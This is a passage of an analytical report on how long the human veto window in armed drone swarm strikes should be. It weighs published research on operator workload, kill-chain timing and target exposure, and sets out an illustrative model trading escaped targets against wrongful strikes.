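# Veto windows and fleeting targets in drone swarm strikes

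## How a veto window works in a drone swarm strike

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with each other and that people command as a group rather than fly individually. If the drones are armed, their software may find and choose targets faster than a person can approve them. One arrangement is for the system to announce an intended strike and carry it out unless a human stops it within a set time, called the veto window.

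A longer veto window gives the human a better chance of seeing that the troop carrier on the screen is really a bus, but it also gives a moving or hiding target a better chance of escaping. This tradeoff matters most for time-sensitive targets, which a commander has marked for immediate response because they are dangerous or will soon be out of reach.

### One person, many drones

Even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it unless it follows a pre-programmed path, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. Swarming would instead let one person run several drones. In the simplest swarms, the drones only avoid attacking the same target. Russia's V2U attack drones do this with coloured wings. A red drone might take the highest-priority target and an orange one the next, and the orange drone takes over the first target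 if the red one misses. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead of it can move up out of turn and lead the drones behind it to do the same, so one drone's error can spread to several.

The Straits Times describes a small swarm by the Ukrainian company Swarmer, in which one operator controls a scout and two bombers. The operator uses the scout to find a target, and the bombers then engage it automatically. Pasika, another Ukrainian system, sends drones to orbit a chosen area until the operator tells them to strike targets he has identified. A human picks the target in both systems, whereas a veto window applies when the software picks it.

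American forces are moving towards the same ratio. Chip.pl's *Trzy cele zwalczone jednocześnie po raz pierwszy w historii* (2026) describes a US test with live munitions in which one soldier supervised three small drones as they attacked three separate targets at once. The soldier gave general orders, and software running on each drone organised the attack. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, has set up a prize competition worth up to $100 million for software that would put one operator in charge of many different unmanned vehicles. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that the general who led the partner organisation wanted commanders to direct such fleets in plain language, stating the effects, limits, timing and priorities they want.

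*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) divides the control of a drone into nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The next handles navigation (routes, arrival times and areas to avoid). The outermost manages the mission and the payload, which for an armed drone includes the weapon. A person who has to fly the aircraft by hand has little attention left for anything else, so one person supervising several drones needs automation to run the inner loops while they manage the outer one.

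Even then, one operator can handle only a modest number of weapons. Among the earlier experiments that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues reviewed, one found that an operator could handle up to twelve highly autonomous Tomahawk cruise missiles, and another put the limit at eight search munitions, assuming coordination software that was not yet operational. An estimate for armed drones attacking air defences, which accounted for workload and the pace of operations, was five. Automation has improved since these figures were produced, but they concern the task that a veto window leaves to the human, which is judging what the drones are about to do.

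A swarm said to be controlled by "one person" may actually be controlled by a team. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme of swarm field experiments called OFFSET, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how one of its teams split the human side into five roles. The swarm commander set objectives and made the plan but did not command the swarm directly; the swarm operator turned the plan into tactics through the control software. This split makes a veto harder in practice, because the person who sees the alert may not have the authority to judge it, and any conversation with someone who does uses up time in the window.

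A human who commands a swarm as a group may also never have given an order about the particular drone that is about to fire. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) presents the OFFSET system, in which the user made gestures on a touch interface and software turned them into a target distribution, a description of where the swarm as a whole should be. Each ground robot received that description, and the group converged on it. If a swarm commanded this way also chose its own targets, the human might first learn of a target when the strike was announced.

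### When silence permits the strike

A veto window is a form of management by exception, in which the machine acts unless a human objects, so the strike goes ahead if the human doesn't respond. The other common arrangement is management by consent, in which the machine acts only if a human approves.

Both appear on a ten-step scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978, in a study of remotely operated undersea machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) made the scale part of a general framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. The scale is as follows, with the wording slightly shortened.

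| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the human decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out that suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Allows the human a restricted time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then necessarily informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked |
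| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if the computer's own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human |

Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, match management by consent to level 5 and management by exception to level 6. They note that one system can operate at different levels for different tasks. A swarm might hold formation with no human involvement but still have to wait at level 6 before it releases a weapon.

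Level 6 specifies a restricted time for the veto but not how long it lasts. A window of half a second and a window of ten minutes both qualify, although they leave the human in very different positions. As the window shrinks towards nothing, level 6 becomes level 7 in practice, because the human learns of the strike too late to stop it. Level 6 remains different from level 5 however long the window is, because if the operator falls asleep, the strike does not happen under consent (level 5) but goes ahead under exception (level 6).

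Neither consent nor exception is clearly better. Consent requires an answer for every strike, and Cummings, Bruni and colleagues warn that this can overload someone supervising several drones. In experiments with up to four simulated drones, Ruff and colleagues first found that consent worked better than manual control or exception, then found no difference in a follow-up. The British organisation Article 36 proposed in 2013 that starting an attack should require a positive action by a human operator. A veto window doesn't meet that requirement, because the strike goes ahead unless the operator stops it. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, objects that such a requirement gives up the speed that makes autonomy worthwhile.

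### One engagement from detection to strike

The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. A veto window is a pause near the end of this chain, and how useful it can be depends on the steps before and after it.

First, a sensor on one of the drones detects an object. Software then classifies the object and, in a swarm, usually assigns it a priority and a drone to attack it. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that in a Swedish test in January 2026, a single small drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the limits of the exercise and pressed the button to start it. A pilot with a continuous connection stood by but did not intervene.

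In a system with a veto window, the software would use the ranking to announce its choice before any weapon fell. The operator's screen shows what the software has chosen and, in a good design, why. Trabucco notes that operators may respond differently to a display giving a 95 percent probability that the target is an enemy than to one emphasising the 5 percent probability that it is not, though the two figures carry the same information.

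Cummings and Mitchell built a version of the veto countdown into a simulator in which one person supervised four drones on a mission to destroy air defences. At the highest level of automation, the computer armed and fired each weapon automatically once the drone met preset rules, such as being at the assigned target within the assigned time slot. Up to 30 seconds before each action, a coloured box appeared beside that drone's timeline, yellow for arming and red for firing, and the operator could use it to veto the action. The drones did not coordinate among themselves, so they were not strictly a swarm, but the operator's job was much the same.

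The veto's purpose was also clear. Operators occasionally received a chat message saying that a target had been removed from the list. The drone could still meet every rule for firing at that target, so only an operator who connected the message with the red box would stop the weapon.

The operator can then veto the strike. If no veto arrives, he may have looked and agreed, but he may also have missed the alert, been busy with another drone or not finished thinking, or the radio link may have failed. According to Chip.pl, drones running the software from the American test continue with their assigned task even after losing all contact with the operator, which protects them against jamming. Combined with a veto window, that feature would let an enemy remove the human check by jamming the link. A designer could avoid this by making a lost link cancel the strike, but the enemy could then stop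 strikes by jamming.

If no veto arrives, the strike goes ahead, and a drone or another sensor checks the damage.

In the simulator, strikes on wrong targets sometimes went ahead because the operator didn't veto them. Operators with veto boxes destroyed more wrong targets than those at two of the three other levels of automation. Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's choice without looking for evidence against it. The evidence is thin, since the study had twelve participants, three at each level, and the difference was not statistically significant. Workload had a clearer effect. Across all levels, participants destroyed seven wrong targets in the sessions with many unexpected events and one in the calmer sessions.

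### The seconds left for thought

The nominal window is the length of the veto window given in a system's specification. The effective window, which is always shorter, is the time the operator has left to think after subtracting link delays, the time to notice the alert and the time to send the veto.

In an illustrative case, a nominal veto window of 10 seconds leaves the operator 6 seconds to think. The alert takes 1 second to travel from the drone to the operator, who needs 1 second to notice it and 1 second to press the right control. The veto then takes 1 second to travel back to the drone.

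The four seconds of overhead stay the same whatever the length of the window, so halving the nominal window from 10 seconds to 5 cuts the operator's time to think from 6 seconds to 1. A 4-second window leaves no time to think, and a system that its makers describe as level 6 then operates at level 7. If the countdown begins only when the alert appears on the operator's screen, the first link delay no longer uses up part of the window and the operator gains a second.

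In a swarm, an operator may have to review several strikes at once. If three drones announce strikes at the same moment, each with 6 effective seconds, an operator who examines them one after another has about 2 seconds for each, and less if switching between them takes time. A window that is long enough for a single drone may therefore be too short for a group.

Michael Carey, in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), argues that human approval of each attack assumes a communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. A veto depends on the same conditions. A poor link lengthens the delays, and a busy operator notices late. Carey reports that engagements already happen faster than operators can meaningfully review them. In his view, approval given in seconds often amounts to a human signing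 off on a machine's judgement. This concern applies with more force to a veto window, where the system can attack without any approval.

Reaction time is the time from a signal to the start of a response, whether or not the response is well judged. Someone who presses "veto" at every flash of red may react very fast without judging anything. Situation awareness means perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and anticipating what happens next. The simulator study measured it by asking operators questions through the chat window. Operators with veto boxes, who had fewer actions to perform, scored highest on understanding current events, though this result was only marginally significant. They did no better at anticipating what came next.

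The catch rate is the share of wrongly chosen targets that a human vetoes within a given window. It would be the most useful figure for defending any particular window. Calculating it requires knowing how many wrong targets came up as well as how many were struck. In the simulator, the number of wrong targets that came up varied between participants because it depended on whether the operator had steered the drones to them.

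The best-documented real veto window comes from air defence. During the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system gave its operators about 15 seconds to veto an engagement, according to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues. It shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Confusing displays and poor training contributed, so the shootdowns do not show that 15 seconds was too short, only that operators can fail to veto an attack on a friendly aircraft in that time.

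### A vehicle fifteen seconds from a residential area

Trabucco opens her article with an invented scene on a near-future battlefield. A single MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone with AI on board, detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote place and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. Operators receive an alert and a request to authorise a strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating and has neither approved nor rejected the strike. With one second left, the drone strikes, and six noncombatants die.

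This is in effect management by exception, because the drone fires if the operator doesn't answer. The request for authorisation makes it look like management by consent, and the operator may well have believed that the drone would not fire without an answer.

If the alert went out at the moment of the prediction, the nominal window was about fourteen seconds. Under the illustrative delays above, the operator would have to begin a veto at least two seconds before the strike for it to arrive in time. Trabucco describes the operator as still deliberating at that point, three seconds before the vehicle reaches the residential area. The operator had been thinking for about ten seconds without reaching a decision, and any later veto would have arrived too late.

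Trabucco does not say whether the noncombatants were in the vehicle or near it, or whether anything on the screen could have revealed them, so it is unclear whether more time would have saved them. She argues that focusing on the operator's last seconds is a mistake, because designers and planners made choices long before then that shaped what the operator could do.

The vehicle's speed and its distance from the residential area set the length of the veto window, regardless of how much time the operator needed. This raises two questions. Does a target that is about to vanish only leave less time for a veto, or does it also justify striking with less checking? And can anyone defend a particular length, whether five seconds or fifteen, using research on how people react and come to understand what they see?

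## How long a fleeting target stays within reach

Trabucco invented the fifteen seconds in her scene. How long a real target stays within reach depends on what it is, what its crew does and how soon a drone notices it. Soldiers and researchers quote figures from a few minutes to 45 minutes.

### Dwell time and remaining dwell

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US military's doctrine on choosing and attacking targets, defines dwell time as the length of time a target "is expected to remain in one location". This definition suits a missile launcher that parks, fires and drives off, but it fits a truck that never stops poorly, because the truck has no dwell time even if a drone could follow it for an hour and hit it at any point. The doctrine has a separate term, identifiable time, for how long a target remains recognisable as a threat before it blends in with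 the objects around it.

Dwell time, in the wider sense a swarm commander needs, is how long a target stays exposed and within reach before it moves, hides or changes its surroundings. It starts when a drone could first see and strike the target, even if no drone has noticed it.

Remaining dwell is the dwell time left when the veto window opens. Suppose a truck has a dwell time of 60 seconds as it crosses a gap between two woods. A drone detects it after 20 seconds, and the software takes another 10 to classify it, assign a drone and announce the strike. The remaining dwell is 30 seconds, and both the veto window and the weapon's flight have to fit into it. If the drone had detected the truck 25 seconds later, the remaining dwell would have been 5 seconds.

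Reach depends on the attacker as well as the target. Benitez (2017), in *It's About Time*, points out that a cruise missile flying at the speed of sound needs 20 minutes to cover 200 miles. At that distance, the missile can't reach a launcher that stays in place for only 15 minutes, but a drone already circling above the launcher has enough time to strike it.

A target can be time-sensitive without being fleeting, though people often use the terms interchangeably. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a time-sensitive target as one that a joint force commander has validated and that requires an immediate response, either because it is a "highly lucrative, fleeting target of opportunity" or because it poses, or will soon pose, a danger to friendly forces. An artillery battery about to open fire meets the second condition even if it will stay in the same field all week.

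Commanders also decide which targets get the label, so it indicates little about how fast a target disappears. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders reserved it for leaders, weapons of mass destruction and terrorists. Aircraft flew 156 missions against these targets and another 686 against "dynamic" targets through the same rapid process, according to Rogers (2006) in *Army Tactical Missile System and Fixed-Wing Aircraft Capabilities*. About four in five missions flown through that process were therefore against targets without the label.

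### Hiding, leaving and mixing with civilians

An attacker can lose a target in three ways, and they have different consequences for a veto window.

Sensors can lose a target that is still in the area if it hides. *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* (Vick, Moore and colleagues, 2002) describes how Serb forces in Kosovo entered villages in small groups at night, drove ethnic Albanians from their homes and then dispersed into the woods. A military vehicle in ordinary traffic can be just as hard to pick out as one in the woods. American radar aircraft over Kosovo could detect moving vehicles but could not distinguish a tank from a tractor pulling refugees, according to *Time-Critical Targeting* (Marzolf, 2004), a thesis by a US Air Force pilot.

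A target may move out of reach while still in view, for example by outrunning a drone with a weak battery or driving under the protection of air defences. In Kosovo, NATO aircraft sometimes identified a target behind heavy air defences but couldn't attack it because there were too few supporting aircraft to suppress those defences.

A drone can still see and hit a target that moves in among civilians, but the strike may now be unlawful or may kill more people than the commander is willing to accept. Serb forces also did this, and Vick and colleagues note that even after they were detected, they were hard to attack without risking injury to civilians.

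This third kind of loss is often temporary, since a truck that drives into a village will usually drive out again. In Trabucco's example, the Reaper could still have reached the vehicle after it entered the residential area, so the fifteen seconds were only how long it would stay in a remote place.

It also creates a danger that the other two don't. If a truck hides during the countdown, the weapon may hit an empty road. If the truck enters a crowded market instead and the drone still fires, the weapon hits the truck and the people around it. A longer window gives the surroundings more time to change, so the software has to check them again before it fires, as well as when it announces the strike.

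### The hunt for Iraq's mobile Scuds

Much of the American concern with fleeting targets goes back to the Gulf War. In January 1991 Iraq began firing Scud ballistic missiles from mobile launchers at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain. The missiles were too inaccurate to matter much militarily, but American leaders feared that Israel would retaliate and that the Arab members would then leave the coalition. By Marzolf's count, the coalition flew more than 4,700 sorties against the launchers.

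Soviet crews took up to 90 minutes to set up and fire the missile on which the Iraqi versions were based. *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, reports that Iraqi crews had cut this to under half an hour, drawing on their experience in the war against Iran, and that coalition planners did not know it. Marzolf says that setting up, firing and leaving took 35 to 45 minutes in all, and that a launcher could leave its site within five minutes of firing.

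Those last five minutes mattered because the launch was the hardest part to conceal. A British special forces sergeant recalled that his patrol could see the fireball from thirty miles across the desert. If the launch was the first sign of a launcher, most of the launcher's dwell time had already passed.

The coalition kept aircraft circling over the launch areas and sent British and American special forces to search on the ground. When a British team found a launcher, its message went to a command centre in Riyadh, then to a radar aircraft, and then to the strike aircraft. A weapon arrived at least 50 minutes after the team identified the launcher. By Marzolf's figures, a launcher spotted at the start of its set-up would have fired and driven away before any bomb fell.

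Iraq fired 88 of these missiles during the war. The rate fell from 4.7 a day in the first week to 1.5 a day afterwards, but the evidence that the hunt caused this drop, as its defenders claimed, is weak. Launches picked up again in the final week, and after the first week crews in southern Iraq fired at about the same rate as crews in the west, although special forces were searching in the west and not in the south. According to the Pentagon's postwar survey, the coalition might have destroyed a few launchers, but there was no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any.

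The coalition seems to have been not only slow to find mobile launchers but also unable to target many of those its aircrews saw. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003) concludes that the coalition was too slow, because finding the launchers took longer than the Iraqis needed to fire and leave. The 50-minute delay for the ground teams supports this. However, circling aircrews visually sighted mobile launchers on 42 occasions and could acquire the target well enough to release a weapon on only eight. In the other 34 cases the aircraft was already there, but its infrared and radar sensors could barely distinguish a launcher from a truck or desert clutter, and the Iraqis had also put out high-quality decoys.

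A faster decision would not have helped those 34 crews. A veto window would have done little harm either, since 15 seconds is 0.5% of a 50-minute delay. The Scud hunt is good evidence that targets can escape a slow kill chain, but not that the seconds spent on human judgement let them escape.

### From sixty minutes to single digits

The American military responded by trying to shorten the whole chain. Benitez, an Air Force weapons officer, recalls a 1990s rule of thumb that a crew had to be good to hit an emerging target in under 60 minutes, good and lucky to do it in under 30, and crazy to try for under 10.

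Around 2000, General John Jumper, then head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, challenged the service to strike emerging targets in "single-digit minutes". He made this a priority after he became the Air Force's chief of staff in 2001. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* (2002) reports that he defined the interval as running from the moment a sensor spotted the target to the moment a shooter locked on to it. This excluded the weapon's flight time, so a force could meet the goal and its weapon could still arrive too late.

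In Afghanistan, one B-52 strike on Taliban tanks and troops took 19 minutes in nearly ideal conditions. The target was in plain sight on a ridge, an American controller was close enough to identify it, and he already had authority to order strikes on targets of that kind. Earlier, in Kosovo, getting more than a dozen governments to approve a strike on a fixed target took an average of 14 days.

Better communication accounted for some of the time saved. Major General Daniel Leaf, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, compared two training flights he took part in shortly after the Kosovo war. British Harrier pilots, who had to follow spoken directions from one landmark to the next, needed about 10 minutes just to find the target. American F-16 pilots with a basic data link found and attacked theirs in less than a minute. But Leaf noted that no data link can produce a nine-minute kill chain when the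 nearest aircraft is 20 minutes away.

Arming the surveillance drone removes that flight. By 2003, operators could match a Predator drone's images to coordinates in less than a minute and fire a missile almost at once. Benitez wrote in 2017 that single-digit response times had become routine.

Claims like this depend on when the timing starts. Benitez's example is an attempt to kill Saddam Hussein in Baghdad on 7 April 2003. Someone reported seeing him at about 2 p.m., a B-1 bomber changed course at 2:48, and its bombs had hit by 3 p.m. The strike took about 12 minutes from the bomber's change of course, but the full kill chain, starting with the sighting, took about an hour.

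These figures describe how fast the attacker was, or hoped to be, not how long enemy vehicles stay in the open. Jumper's ten minutes, for example, was a goal for his own service. The figures still matter for a veto window, because the human's share of the time grows as the other steps get faster. A fifteen-second veto takes up about 3 percent of a nine-minute chain, but a quarter of the time when an armed drone overhead can go from detection to strike in one minute.

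### Which exposure times anyone has measured

Individual people may offer the shortest opportunities. In *New Tools Can Make Intelligence Collection More Responsive to Time-Sensitive Targets* (2007), a summary of RAND research, Rhodes, Hagen and Westergren write that targets such as individual terrorists may expose themselves to detection and attack for periods "as brief as a few minutes". They are writing about recent conflicts in general, and do not say how many targets are exposed so briefly or whether some are exposed for less time.

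Accounts of exposure in Ukraine are mostly anecdotes, although the war there ought to be the best source of current figures. The Australian Army Research Centre says that uncrewed systems provide 86 percent of the targeting data available to Ukrainian commanders. In Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), the Ukrainian tank platoon commander Valentyn Bohdanov says that armoured vehicles won't enter an open field because drones would pepper them. His own tank stays under netting. His remarks are good evidence that crews now avoid exposure, but he gives no figure for how long a crew can risk it.

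The Economist's *Engines of war* reports what another Ukrainian officer told the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank. The officer said it took "hours" to halt one tank with a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers by its onboard camera, while five precision-guided shells knocked out three tanks within two minutes of a drone spotting them. These are one officer's recollections of how long the attacks took. The three tanks may have been in view for much longer than two minutes, or might have stayed there for another hour if nobody had fired.

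The table sets these figures side by side.

| Target | Time | What the time covers | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi Scud launcher, 1991 | Under 30 minutes | Preparing and firing | Postwar account of how crews worked, in *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* |
| Iraqi Scud launcher, 1991 | 35 to 45 minutes | Setting up, firing and leaving | Typical range, in Marzolf |
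| Iraqi Scud launcher, 1991 | Within 5 minutes | From firing to leaving | How fast a crew could leave, in Marzolf |
| Individual terrorists | As little as a few minutes | Exposure to detection and attack | General statement by Rhodes and colleagues |
| Three tanks in Ukraine | 2 minutes | From spotting to destruction by shells | One officer's account, in The Economist |
| One tank in Ukraine | "Hours" | Halting it with a drone | The same officer's account |
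| Vehicle in Trabucco's scene | 15 seconds | Until it enters a residential area | Invented |

No row in the table is a strict measurement of dwell time, which would need start and end times for a large set of exposures. The Scud figures come closest, but they are only typical values or limits. The table has no figures for artillery or air-defence launchers. Marzolf puts mobile rocket launchers and surface-to-air missiles in the same class as Scuds, as targets that move quickly and use deception to limit their exposure. He also notes that air-defence crews keep their radar transmissions short for fear of attack, but he does not say how short.

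Even good measurements would go out of date, because crews change their behaviour to suit the weapons they face. The Iraqis shortened their launch procedure to avoid detection. Bohdanov remembers tanks fighting each other in the open earlier in the same war. If a commander sets a veto window using last year's exposure times and the strikes succeed, the surviving crews have a reason to spend less time in the open.

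### Why an average can mislead

Dwell time, or how long a target stays exposed, varies even among targets of the same type, and the average doesn't show this variation, which matters most for a short veto window.

The average time that targets stay exposed can make a veto window look harmless when it would let many of them escape. Suppose two sectors of a front each have ten vehicles that break cover once. In the first sector, every vehicle stays in the open for ten minutes. In the second, four vehicles dash across a road in 12 seconds and the other six stay out for about sixteen and a half minutes, so the average is also ten minutes. If drones notice every vehicle and announce the strike the instant it appears, a 15-second veto window would let no vehicle escape in the first sector, ignoring the weapon's flight time, but four out of ten would escape in the second.

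Satellite pictures can make this worse, because a picture taken at a random moment is more likely to catch a vehicle that stays in the open for a long time. In the second sector, the ten vehicles spend a total of 100 minutes in the open, and the four dashes account for only 48 seconds of that. Fewer than one sighting in a hundred would therefore be of a dashing vehicle, although dashes make up 40 percent of the exposures. Drones that watched the road continuously would see every dash. If a planner chose the window from satellite pictures, the swarm would lose far more targets than expected, even if the enemy hadn't changed its behaviour.

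The time a target has left depends on when the drones notice it. If a drone arrives at a random moment during a vehicle's ten-minute stay, the vehicle has five minutes left on average, but it may have nine minutes or ten seconds. So even a target type with a long and steady dwell time can sometimes be about to leave when the veto window opens. Commanders could use the share of targets with less than 5, 10 or 30 seconds left when the strike announcement appears, but none of the published figures above provides it.

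The shortest exposures also give the software and the human the least imagery to work with. A vehicle visible for 12 seconds may appear from only one angle, perhaps through dust, so the targets most likely to escape during a veto window may also be the ones that most need checking.

### A swarm that keeps the target in view

All of this assumes that a target is lost once it hides or drives away, which may be less true when a swarm loiters overhead. If the truck crosses the gap between the two woods in 60 seconds and the drones stay, they can strike it when it comes out on the far side of the second wood.

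The truck is then much less fleeting than it looked. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, Leaf said it was very valuable to have a surveillance aircraft that could "park overhead and stare" until the target emerged again. With an armed swarm, the commander doesn't have to wait for a second aircraft to attack. The opportunity to strike lasts roughly as long as the drones keep watching, except while the truck is under the trees. Drones can also follow the truck if it drives away, or wait for it to come out if it enters a village. Whether a target is fleeting therefore depends on who is watching it and for how long, as well as on what the target does.

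Marzolf made a similar argument in his thesis. He contrasted a reactive approach, in which a sensor finds the target and an aircraft then attacks it, with a preemptive one, in which small, cheap munitions already loiter where targets are likely to appear. He thought the reactive approach would not be ready until about 2020 and recommended loitering munitions until then. He identified prediction as their weakness, since munitions loitering over the wrong valley achieve nothing. Watching from close by also has to start early, because the Predators of his time cruised at 70 to 90 knots and needed more than an hour to fly 100 miles. By then, a Scud crew could have set up, fired and left.

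Persistent watching makes a strike much less urgent when the only risk is that the target might escape, but it doesn't help when the target is about to do harm. If a launcher crew is raising a missile, the deadline is the launch, and drones overhead can delay it only by attacking. A commander who wants a short veto window in both cases therefore needs a separate argument for each.

Battery life also limits how long a drone can watch a target. Suppose a small drone can fly for 30 minutes and needs 10 minutes to reach the target area and 10 to return. That leaves 10 minutes for watching. If it then needs 10 minutes on the ground for a fresh battery, it can watch for only 10 minutes in every 40, so keeping one truck under constant watch takes four drones. A swarm of twenty could watch five trucks this way, with no drones left to search for others.

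Cover is harder to overcome by adding drones. A truck may enter a wood, a tunnel or a large building, and a similar truck may come out. Unless the drones can confirm that it is the same truck, they have to start identifying it again. A swarm that assumes it is the same one may apply the old classification to the wrong vehicle. Poor weather can also make cameras lose sight of a target. Marzolf cites records showing that poor weather was a factor half the time in three of the four main regions where American forces expected to fight.

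The enemy can also shoot down the surveillance drones. Ground fire brought down two Predators during their first European deployment, in 1995, and the Air Force lost more than 19 others to various causes over the following years. By 2002 a Predator cost about $7.3 million, and Marzolf expected commanders to hesitate before sending one over defended areas. Small drones cost much less, so a commander can accept more losses, but each loss can still interrupt surveillance just as the target moves.

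If jamming cuts the radio link and the drones carry on without it, like those in the American test, the truck stays within the swarm's reach, but the operator can no longer see it.

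## What each second of the window costs and gains

Published exposure times don't show how many targets have only a few seconds of exposure left when a swarm announces a strike, so any estimate of the targets lost to a veto window depends on an assumption about how much longer they will stay exposed. The model in this section is the report's own illustration, and it uses round numbers instead of measurements to show which quantities determine the best window length and how strongly.

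### How many targets leave during the countdown

Suppose a target is equally likely to leave in any given second, however long it has already been there. Statisticians call this an exponential distribution, and it needs only one number, the average remaining dwell, m. A window of w seconds then loses this share of the targets:

1 − exp(−w/m)

The term exp(−w/m) is the share of targets still within reach when the window closes. It equals 1 with no window and falls towards 0 as the window gets longer. If m is 60 seconds, about one in sixty of the remaining targets leaves each second.

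| Average remaining dwell | Lost in a 5 s window | Lost in a 10 s window | Lost in a 30 s window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 seconds | 0.8% | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| 60 seconds | 8% | 15% | 39% |
| 15 seconds | 28% | 49% | 86% |

During a ten-second veto window, almost none of the targets that stay for ten minutes on average will leave, but half of those that stay for fifteen seconds on average will. Most published exposure times run to minutes, but the time a target has left when the window opens is shorter.

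According to *Modeling Kill Chains Probabilistically* (2020), planners often use a cruder method, comparing one fixed estimate of how long the kill chain takes with one fixed estimate of how long the target is vulnerable, which gives only a yes or a no. If every target stayed for exactly 60 seconds, a 10-second window would lose none of them, provided the weapon arrived in the remaining 50. If the stays were exponentially distributed with the same average, the window would lose 15 percent.

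The exponential assumption fits a truck on an unpredictable errand better than a missile crew following a drill. A crew that has just begun to set up will almost certainly still be there in fifteen seconds, while one that has just fired is about to leave. The chance of losing such a crew during the window therefore depends mostly on which stage of its routine it had reached when the drones found it.

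### What the human adds

The benefit of waiting depends on the catch rate, the share of wrongly chosen targets that the human vetoes. Here the model assumes a curve. For the first three seconds the human catches nothing, because link delays and other overhead use up that time. After that the catch rate climbs quickly, then more slowly, towards a ceiling of 80 percent:

c(w) = 0.8 × (1 − exp(−(w − 3)/5)) for windows longer than 3 seconds

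This gives a catch rate of 26 percent at 5 seconds, 60 percent at 10, 73 percent at 15 and just under 80 percent at 30. The ceiling allows for errors that more time with the same picture would not reveal, such as taking a bus for a troop carrier when the two look exactly alike from above. The curve's shape is plausible, but its numbers are invented rather than drawn from evidence on how quickly people judge what they see.

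Two more quantities complete the model. One is e, the share of announced targets that are wrong. The other is the harm weight, H, which is how bad a wrong strike is compared with how good a correct one is. A correct strike counts as +1, a wrong strike as −H, and a target that escapes or that the human vetoes counts as 0. The average value of an announced strike is then:

exp(−w/m) × [(1 − e) − e × (1 − c(w)) × H]

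The factor in front of the brackets is the share of targets still there when the window closes. The brackets contain the value of correct strikes minus the harm from wrong strikes that the human failed to stop. A longer window lowers the share of targets still there but raises the value in the brackets.

Operations researchers have long studied this tradeoff. *Some Weapon System Survival Probability Models* treats the chance that a shot kills its target as rising over time, because the shooter locates the target better, or falling, because the target may have moved. Adding a human veto mostly adds H, the harm from a wrong strike, which may kill a busload of people rather than just waste ammunition, as a miss does.

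### The weight on a wrong strike

If e is 0.05, 95 of every 100 announced targets are right and 5 are wrong. With no window, a swarm strikes all 100. If H is 20, the five wrong strikes do 100 units of harm and the 95 correct ones are worth only 95, so the commander would do better not to strike. A window changes that by preventing most of the wrong strikes.

| Average remaining dwell | Best window if H = 20 | Correct strikes per 100 announced | Wrong strikes per 100 announced | Best window if H = 10 |
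|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 seconds | 27 s | 91 | 1 | 23 s |
| 60 seconds | 16 s | 73 | 1 | 12 s |
| 15 seconds | 10 s | 49 | 1 | None |

The counts of correct and wrong strikes are for the windows in the second column, rounded to whole strikes.

The best window ends when another second would lose more than it gains. With an average remaining dwell of 60 seconds, every second loses about 1.7 percent of the remaining targets. The tenth second raises the catch rate by about 4 percentage points, which is well worth that loss when H is 20. The twentieth raises it by about half a point, which is too little to justify the loss.

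The bottom row shows most clearly that human data alone can't settle the window's length. At an average of 15 seconds, a 10-second window gives up about 46 correct strikes and prevents about 4 wrong ones, so between 11 and 12 correct strikes are lost for each wrong one prevented. A commander who thinks a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as a correct one is good should accept that trade. One who puts it at 10 times should choose a window of zero, because every other length loses at least about 11 correct strikes for each wrong one prevented. The two could make these different choices while agreeing on the catch-rate curve and everything else about how fast people think.

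At that average, the best window is zero until H reaches about 11, then jumps to between six and seven seconds. A window of two or three seconds is never best, because it lets targets escape without catching any errors.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) also weigh harm in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, which gives a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should respond to a failure. The criterion depends on how often each misses real failures and raises false alarms, the prior probability of a failure, and the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions. Setting a veto window implies a harm weight, even if nobody states it. For example, with a 5 percent error rate and an average remaining dwell of 15 seconds, having no window makes sense in this report's model only if H is below about 11.

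Some commanders will reasonably object to valuing civilian deaths in destroyed vehicles. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value. One alternative is to cap the share of wrong targets among the strikes that go ahead. With the same catch-rate curve, a 2 percent cap requires a window of just over 10 seconds, whether targets stay for ten minutes or fifteen seconds. No window can meet a 1 percent cap, because the operator misses one wrong target in five however long the window lasts. With a cap, the calculation no longer needs H or the dwell time, but someone still has to choose between 2 percent and 1 percent, and facts about human perception can't settle that choice.

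### Assumptions that fail in practice

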